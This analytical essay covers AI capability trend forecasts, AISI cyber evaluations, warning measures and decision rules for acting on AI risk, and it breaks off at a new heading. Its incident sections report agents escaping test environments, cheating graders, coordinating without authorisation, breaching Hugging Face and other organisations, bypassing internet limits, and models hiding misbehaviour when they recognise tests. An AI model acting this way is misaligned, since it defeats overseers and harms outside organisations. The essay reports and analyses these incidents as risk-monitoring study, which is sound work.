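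The three growing trends give dates for the one-month task that differ by only ten months. The choice between those three and the saturating trend, which has a ceiling on ability, matters more, but the fit gives no reason to prefer either. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

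The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known. It estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the exponential trend, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. At that pace, GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours would grow to about 11 hours by April 2026. Mythos Preview scored higher, at 16 hours, but a single result can't distinguish the exponential trend from the two faster ones when intervals are as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

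Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the comparison left out the older models. With data back to 2019, he expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best, and the others to fit badly. The post's author then added the older data, and the four trends still fitted about equally well. But they all fitted poorly at a visible kink in the series, where growth speeds up around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so a single smooth curve may be the wrong description.

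The exchange also covered the 80% horizon, which the author claimed METR had overstated about tenfold. The author argued that an AI may have an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task but a much lower average chance across all one-hour tasks, because the hardest ones pull the average down. Kwa answered that METR's method already comes close to the average across all tasks, and the author withdrew the claim that METR had measured the typical task. They didn't resolve the size of the gap. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and the reanalysis about 5. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models.

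A disagreement of that size would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust an AI with an hour's work, but it matters less for the shape of the trend. In the reanalysis, switching from the typical task to the average across tasks delays the projected date when AI reaches 80% success on one-month tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trend.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The kink suggests that AI progress is speeding up, not that it has passed its turning point. METR's first paper noted that the time horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, only six data points supported this. That update had more data points and put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

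Those three figures correspond to growth of about 17-fold, sevenfold and 3.6-fold a year, so the forecast depends heavily on the starting date. The 89-day figure predates METR's correction in March and falls below the reanalysis's interval. A doubling time of around four months is a safer summary of recent growth than three.

The direction of the change still matters to the dispute, because the doubling time on a logistic curve can only get longer. If the doubling time got shorter in 2024, no single logistic curve describes the whole series, whether its turning point is in 2025 or 2035. A succession of S-curves or the two-part model of Ge and colleagues could describe it.

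Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, so models should pass through that range quickly. This can't explain the acceleration, because growth was faster after that range than within it. By METR's current estimates, the leading time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it doubled about every three and a half months.

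Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the WeirdML benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. This is a stricter test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because it scores the curves only on data they were not fitted to.

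Three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML was the exception. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend with much confidence.

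Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate, since several accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as the pair of lines. None of the eight candidates was an S-curve. Two allowed for a break in the trend and could have revealed slower growth after it, but the test was designed to find acceleration. The three measures that sped up also consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error.

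Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but they disagree about what happens next. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models has no ceiling, while the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has one close by. Past scores can't settle which is right, because that depends on how much further developers can improve reasoning and whether they find another source of gains when they no longer can.

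### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite had few tasks left that could show where their ability ended. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With the Mythos result in May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

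The forecasts of METR and of Ge and colleagues were due to diverge in July 2026, but from May onwards the suite could no longer measure horizons in the range where they would differ. A plateau at 20 hours and a jump to 40 would have been hard to tell apart.

The long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. Barry estimates that only about five of the 30 longest have times from people who completed them. METR uses estimates for the others, and Barry had heard that, for a set of tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. If the horizon doubles every four months, a threefold error equals more than six months of progress.

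Adding longer tasks is expensive, and METR will find it harder to keep measuring AI this way the faster AI improves. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that 50 new 32-hour tasks, each completed by two people, would require at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a suite that stays equally far ahead of the models would need 256-hour tasks a year later, and 25,600 hours of work.

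Longer tasks wouldn't fix every problem with the suite. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, many from its own circles. If those people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. But the artificial tasks could distort the trend. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. If AI improves faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, the chart overstates growth as well as ability.

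### Measurements since October 2026

METR published two new pieces of evidence in November 2026. The first concerns a single company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from models that Anthropic hadn't released. They found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

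Taken at face value, this contradicts a slowdown that began in mid-2025. But outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

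The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. But Anthropic had been behind its competitors and caught up during this period, so its index could accelerate without the best AI overall improving any faster.

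The second piece of evidence is the longer task suite in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is the first evidence from METR's own tasks about the period after July 2026, when growth levels off in the two-part model. It counts against a plateau that soon, although METR only estimated how long the new tasks would take people, and four or five months is a short time in which to recognise a gradual slowdown.

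Data from inside AI companies look less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

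The size of the gap isn't evidence of a turning point. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark on the same curve. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and so need less time for a task than the outsiders METR paid. The slower growth is stronger evidence, since a delay alone wouldn't cause it. But it covers only a few months, and people may give harder tasks to better models, which could keep the success rate flat even as the models improve.

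The November update also included tasks that can't be scored automatically. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two verbal grades a year apart can show that the models have improved, but telling whether the improvement is speeding up or slowing down would require at least three measurements on a scale with equal steps.

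## Do measures of AI risk move before harm occurs?

A capability can double several times before anyone is harmed, and then harm can follow within weeks. A measure of that capability is useful as a warning only if it moves early enough for people to respond. METR's time horizon is one of the earliest measures available. Other measures are more closely tied to harm but leave less time. The table orders the main kinds from leading to lagging.

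| Kind of measure | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of component skills | Whether an AI can do one part of a harmful task | Whether it can put the parts together |
| Tests of whole tasks | Whether it can finish the task in a simulation | Real defences, and whether it would try without instructions |
| Near misses | Events that could have led to serious harm but didn't | Anything that nobody noticed or passed on |
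| Recorded incidents | Harmful events that someone observed and made public | Unreported events, and how often AI ran without trouble |
| Economic and social statistics | Effects large enough to show in a whole population | Harm to a few people, and the cause of a change |

Cyber attacks are the best test of how much warning measures of AI risk give, because several groups were measuring AI's hacking skills when AI systems began breaking into real companies.

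### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has a set of short hacking exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI times experts on some exercises and estimates how long they would take on the rest. It then works out each model's 80% time horizon, which is the expert time for exercises the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

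In November 2025 AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

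A revision of that size can change a trend's classification from gradual to acute. Suppose that in November 2025 the measure stood at a quarter of some danger threshold, and that a response would take 12 months to take effect. With a doubling time of 8 months, the measure would reach the threshold in 16 months, leaving four months to spare. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would reach the threshold in just over nine months, before the response could take effect.

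AISI checked how much the February figure depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows that the fit is stable, but it doesn't show how well the fit predicts. AISI's estimate from three months earlier was far outside the range, and so were the next two models.

The suite was also running out of difficult tasks. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but an attacker who can pay for more tokens could achieve more with the same model.

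### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Single exercises can also hide important differences between models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But it completed over 85% of the easier "apprentice" exercises, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

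The models differed much more on a whole attack. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take control and extract protected data. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

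No model had finished the simulation until April 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on industrial equipment. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

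Anyone who followed only the completion rate would have seen zero for every model up to and including Opus 4.6. A simple calculation shows why the average number of steps moved sooner. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p and a failed step ends the attempt. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability p³², and the average number of steps completed is:

p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
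|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

The average more than doubles between the first two rows, but full completion remains too rare to expect even once in ten attempts. Full completion rises quickly after that. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same all-or-nothing effect in arithmetic, where success required five correct digits instead of 32 completed steps.

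Zero completions in ten attempts is also weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that finishes a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 in 10 is similarly weak evidence of improvement, since two equally able versions could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average is steadier because even a failed attempt adds information.

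Real steps aren't equally hard, however. If they were, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one averaging 22 would finish 46% of the time. AISI observed 0% and 30%. Small samples may explain the difference, but so could a few especially hard steps where many attempts end. In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck at such a step, in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. The average can stay flat for several models that get stuck at the same step, then jump when a model gets past it.

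The warning also lasted only about two months, from the release of a model that averaged half the steps to the announcement of one that finished them all. In that time, a company could install overdue security updates but not replace its old systems.

Finishing the simulation also didn't prove that a model could attack a real company. AISI's network had no defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but left open whether it could succeed against better-defended ones. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but a few weeks without a catastrophe are a lagging measure and can't rule out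 later harm.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and no human had directed them to attack anyone outside. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorised exchange of messages.

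Several near misses preceded the Hugging Face breach. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It counts days from 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What staff saw | Timing | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a shared message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About six weeks before | The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board |
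| 27 June | A security alert about agents moving through the network | 14 days before | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage that agents had caused | 6 days before | Staff repaired the system and resumed testing |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | 8 days after | Staff began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day |

Stopping a test takes hours at most, so even the alert of 27 June left plenty of time. The near misses came early enough to act on, but the people who saw them either didn't understand them or didn't report them. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also calculates that the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

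An even earlier measure was available in OpenAI's training records. Staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent during the run. They made these measurements only after the attack, once they knew what to look for.

Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a METR report with 44 earlier cases of agents at several companies acting against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments. Anyone who had treated each case as a sign of a coming major attack would probably have raised dozens of false alarms. The prosecutor's fallacy applies here too, since nobody has published how many similar alerts were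 not followed by harm.

METR had nevertheless drawn a useful conclusion from the evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission). It judged that the agents couldn't yet make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially "in the coming months". METR published the report in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

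Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this only at the end of July. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

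Also in April, AISI announced the first full completion of The Last Ones. This simulation may therefore have given no warning of the first real breaches, and only a few months' warning before the public heard about them.

AISI's tests had indicated that the best models could carry out long attacks on weak networks. But AISI had told the models to attack and given them access, so the tests didn't indicate whether agents would attack outsiders without instructions. The tests also didn't cover large numbers of agents sharing discoveries across separate tasks. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July attack, so the public had no scores for it to watch.

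*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, proposes monitoring this risk with indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use. Analysts decide beforehand which observable events would point to a particular danger. On-call staff with such a list might have recognised the message board as a warning sign. But a list drawn up before 2026 might well have omitted agents leaving notes for each other.

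### When a model recognises a test

The July attack also revealed a weakness in the tests. Agents had read about the test online and were reasoning about how it would score them. Greenblatt reports that they found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats. A high score on such a test can overstate how well a model solves the intended problems.

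A model can also look safer than it is if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose one version of a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks. It recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, so testers see misbehaviour 0.5% of the time. The next version misbehaves twice as often, in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests, so testers see misbehaviour only 0.2% of the time, less than half the previous measured rate.

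This problem weakens some results more than others. A model that completes all 32 steps without cheating has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the situation, but a model that fails may be either unable to finish or holding back. Successes are therefore stronger evidence about capability than failures. In tests of whether a model behaves well, testers have more reason to doubt a reassuring result than a worrying one.

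A model's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its test infrastructure. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Testing the model only in that setup would have revealed little about how it might behave in OpenAI's own laboratory.

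### A risk that did not appear as expected

In biology, component tests raised an alarm that a later experiment didn't confirm. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post by one of the experiment's researchers. This raised fears that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to the leading language models of summer 2025, along with the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

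Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, who expected a much larger effect (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the tasks, and 12% of those without it. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

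Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

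Before April 2026, AISI saw this pattern in its network simulation, where models were getting further but none had finished. The laboratory result could therefore be an early point on a similar curve. But the AI carries out every step of the simulation, so a better model can improve all of them, whereas in the laboratory a beginner has to handle the cells and spot the AI's mistakes. Models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear how much they would help with the physical work.

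Studies of earlier stages found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. These results are compatible with the trial, because a good plan is only one part of the work. The Transformer article also cites internal AISI studies in which beginners with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, which are harder to reconcile with the trial.

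The trial's age limits how reassuring its result can be. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to the METR post, which recommends repeating such trials every six months. Hong and colleagues also caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, after seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They based this forecast of very slow change on a single trial, whose result they had just misjudged badly, though they may have been right to trust the laboratory result over the question-and-answer tests.

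### Why incident counts mislead

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue for counting incidents in the real world because models may behave in tests in ways they never would in ordinary use. They look for these incidents in publicly available information.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, found over 300 incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That was nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

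The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded

If people use AI 20% more and record a 50% larger share of what goes wrong, the count rises by 80% even though AI is behaving no worse. People had more reason to pay attention in July, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th and OpenAI admitted its part on the 21st. The near doubling may still include a real increase in misbehaviour. To find out, researchers would need to know how much people used these systems each month and how thoroughly they looked for problems.

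Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that rising incident counts partly reflect closer media scrutiny, and that the news covers only some of what happens. US airlines must report accidents and certain incidents by law. The AI Incident Database had no such compulsory reports to draw on, so it began with already notorious cases. The OECD's monitor also relies on the news, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The May near misses at OpenAI couldn't have appeared in either source at the time because they weren't yet public.

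Counting cases can also make a developer that searches thoroughly and finds three look worse than one that never searches. After the summer's disclosures, METR searched its own past tests for agents that had hacked outsiders and has so far found none. Publishing the number of tests searched, even when a search finds nothing, would make the counts easier to compare.

Incident counts also don't reflect severity. The AI Incident Database merges all reports about one event into a single entry, so an attack by hundreds of agents adds one to the total, the same as a chatbot giving one customer harmful advice.

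### Employment of young workers

Employment figures come last in the sequence. They measure a different kind of harm from hacking, but many people look to them for proof that AI is changing the world. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, but it does not find that AI has displaced workers across the economy.

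The cause of the gap is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, both at about the time ChatGPT appeared. These changes would have hurt young programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. "Exposed" usually means AI could do many of a job's tasks, whether or not the employer uses it. Comparing workers within the same company removes some of these influences, but it doesn't remove the effect of a general decision to hire fewer beginners in one kind of job.

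Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figure would be a late warning. Employers first have to try a model, trust it and change their plans, and many then hire fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing staff. Suppose everyone in an occupation starts at 22, and employers cut hiring at that age by 20%. After a year, only the 22-year-olds are fewer, so employment among 22- to 25-year-olds is down 5%. The full 20% drop takes four years to appear. An AI capability that doubles every four months would have grown eightfold before statisticians could measure the 5% drop.

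## When should a gradual trend trigger action?

People who watch a gradual trend have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one late alarm. Someone who waited for employment statistics before acting on AI would raise few false alarms, but would react late to a real problem. Acting on an early test result avoids that delay, but the effort may go into preventing a harm that would never have come.

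### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose a fruit grower can pay to protect a crop from frost, or save the money and risk losing the crop. C is the cost of acting, L is the loss that acting averts, and p is the probability of harm if nobody acts. Acting costs C whatever the weather does. Not acting costs p × L on average, so acting is cheaper when:

p > C/L

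If protection costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the grower should act whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

Most alarms will then be false, even if the grower is doing everything right. Over 100 nights, each with a 6% chance of frost, a grower who acts every night pays 100 and prevents about 120 in losses, although 94 of the alarms are false.

An unreliable signal can also be worth following. In the earlier example of 100 markets, five reached a tipping point, and the warning signal appeared in four of them and in 19 that didn't tip. Suppose each tipping point does 20 units of damage, and acting in a market costs 1 unit and prevents that damage. Ignoring the signal costs 100, and so does acting in every market. Acting only on the 23 alarms costs 23, plus 20 for the tipping point the signal missed. The total is 43, less than half the cost of either alternative, even though most of the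 alarms were false.

### What the rule leaves out

An action rarely averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, the threshold in the example doubles to 10%. How much an action averts can also depend on its timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI can go wrong. His argument is plausible for research on the models themselves, but people could also have used the time to write laws and set up independent testing. That work takes years and doesn't require a powerful model to study.

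Partial measures can also make it worth acting earlier. A step that costs 0.1 and averts a fifth of the loss, or 4, is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 2.5%. Once that step is in place, the full response can avert only the remaining 16, so its threshold rises to 6.25%. A government that considers only the full response would take the partial step too late.

Waiting has a value too, if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose the chance of harm is 10%, and a test in three months will show for certain whether the harm is coming. Acting now costs 1. Waiting means paying 1 only in the one case in ten where the test is positive, or 0.1 on average. But if the delay allows extra damage of 10, waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 10), or 1.1, and acting now is slightly better. In general, with E for the extra damage, waiting is cheaper when:

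p < C/(C + E)

Astronomers could wait for more data in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) as an uncertainty that further measurements resolved. More measurements help less with AI trends, because it is hard to tell from early points on a curve where it will level off. Waiting for a test that can settle a particular question is therefore more useful than waiting for a few more data points.

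The rule also compares average losses, which suits a fruit grower who faces the same decision every spring but works much less well for a loss that nobody can recover from. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the deadline is the day people lose the ability to change the outcome, which could come years before the harm. In one of his scenarios, fairly weak AI spreads through the economy and makes so much money that political opposition prevents a slowdown. The time needed to respond would then grow with the trend, so a deadline based on today's response time would be too late.

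A commenter objected that a point of no return depends on the means available, since a stronger net can catch a falling ball later in its fall, and Kokotajlo agreed. People can therefore move the deadline by preparing the means in advance, for example by giving a regulator the power to halt a training run.

False alarms can also make people less willing to listen the next time. If F is the cost of that lost credibility, the threshold becomes:

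p > (C + F)/(L + F)

With F at 2, it rises from 5% to about 14%. In 2023, when experts and politicians began to speak publicly about human extinction, some people who shared the concern feared the warning had come too early. If no catastrophe had happened by 2028, leaders who had supported the warning might look foolish and refuse to listen just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive results and smaller harms, so people would be unlikely to dismiss the whole concern as silly.

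Both sides can point to evidence from 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's latest warning partly because the blogger has heard similar ones since 2019. But when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It is also hard to regain credibility by being right, because if the response prevents the harm, the warning can look just like a false alarm.

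### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. An insurer can base the probability of a car accident on millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Neither method is available for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. If the threshold for action is 5%, estimates of 0.5% and 50% lead to opposite decisions.

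They also doubt that anyone can estimate the other terms. A restriction on AI might increase the danger, for instance by concentrating the technology in a few companies. If extinction is almost infinitely bad, as some people believe, C/L is close to zero and even a tiny probability would justify almost any cost. And they argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

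These are strong objections to basing a law on one person's estimate of 10%. But a government that doesn't act is also making a choice, which makes sense only if the harm is unlikely enough or the remedy is expensive or ineffective enough. The calculation is still useful for comparing measures. People who disagree widely about the probability can agree on a measure that is cheap and would help in many possible futures.

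### Thresholds set in advance

AI developers' main practical answer is to decide in advance how they will respond to test results. A developer describes a capability that would make serious harm possible, chooses tests for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches that capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to capability and risk thresholds in this way, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

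The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

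Setting the threshold in advance lets people argue about it before they know which model will cross it. Nobody then has to be the first to look alarmed, a difficulty Yudkowsky describes in his fire alarm argument.

The level that triggers the safeguards has to be lower than the danger threshold, because AI keeps improving between tests and while staff put the safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on one test, and nobody tests again until the next scheduled date. The trigger should therefore be no higher than:

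H × 2^(−(T + R)/D)/m

As before, H is the danger threshold, R is the response time and D is the doubling time. T is the time between tests, and m allows for tests that understate what a model can do. The table assumes a doubling time of four months and safeguards that take two months to put in place.

| Time between tests | Highest safe trigger, if tests are accurate | Highest safe trigger, if tests may read a third too low (m = 1.5) |
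|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59% of the danger threshold | 40% |
| 3 months | 42% | 28% |
| 6 months | 25% | 17% |
| 12 months | 9% | 6% |

If the doubling time shortens to three months, the 28% in the second row falls to 21%. A developer that never updates its margin can lose it even if its tests and rules stay the same.

Capabilities also grow in steps, since a new model can be much better than the last, as Claude Opus 4.6 was. A margin that covers only average growth would be too small for such a jump, so a developer also needs to test each new model before giving it wide access, even if no scheduled test is due.

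The burden of proof matters as much as the margin because it determines what happens after an inconclusive test. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* attributes to Amodei a checkpoint system in which a developer whose model reaches a set capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further or deploying it. Under that system, the developer would have to wait if a test was inconclusive, whereas a rule that required action only once a test had proved the danger would let the developer carry on.

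OpenAI has used a cautious version of this, treating a model as having reached a level when it can't rule that out. This guards against reading too much into a few failed attempts. But once the tests become too easy, nobody can rule out the level for any strong model, so the trigger no longer distinguishes between strong models.

### What prompted action in 2026

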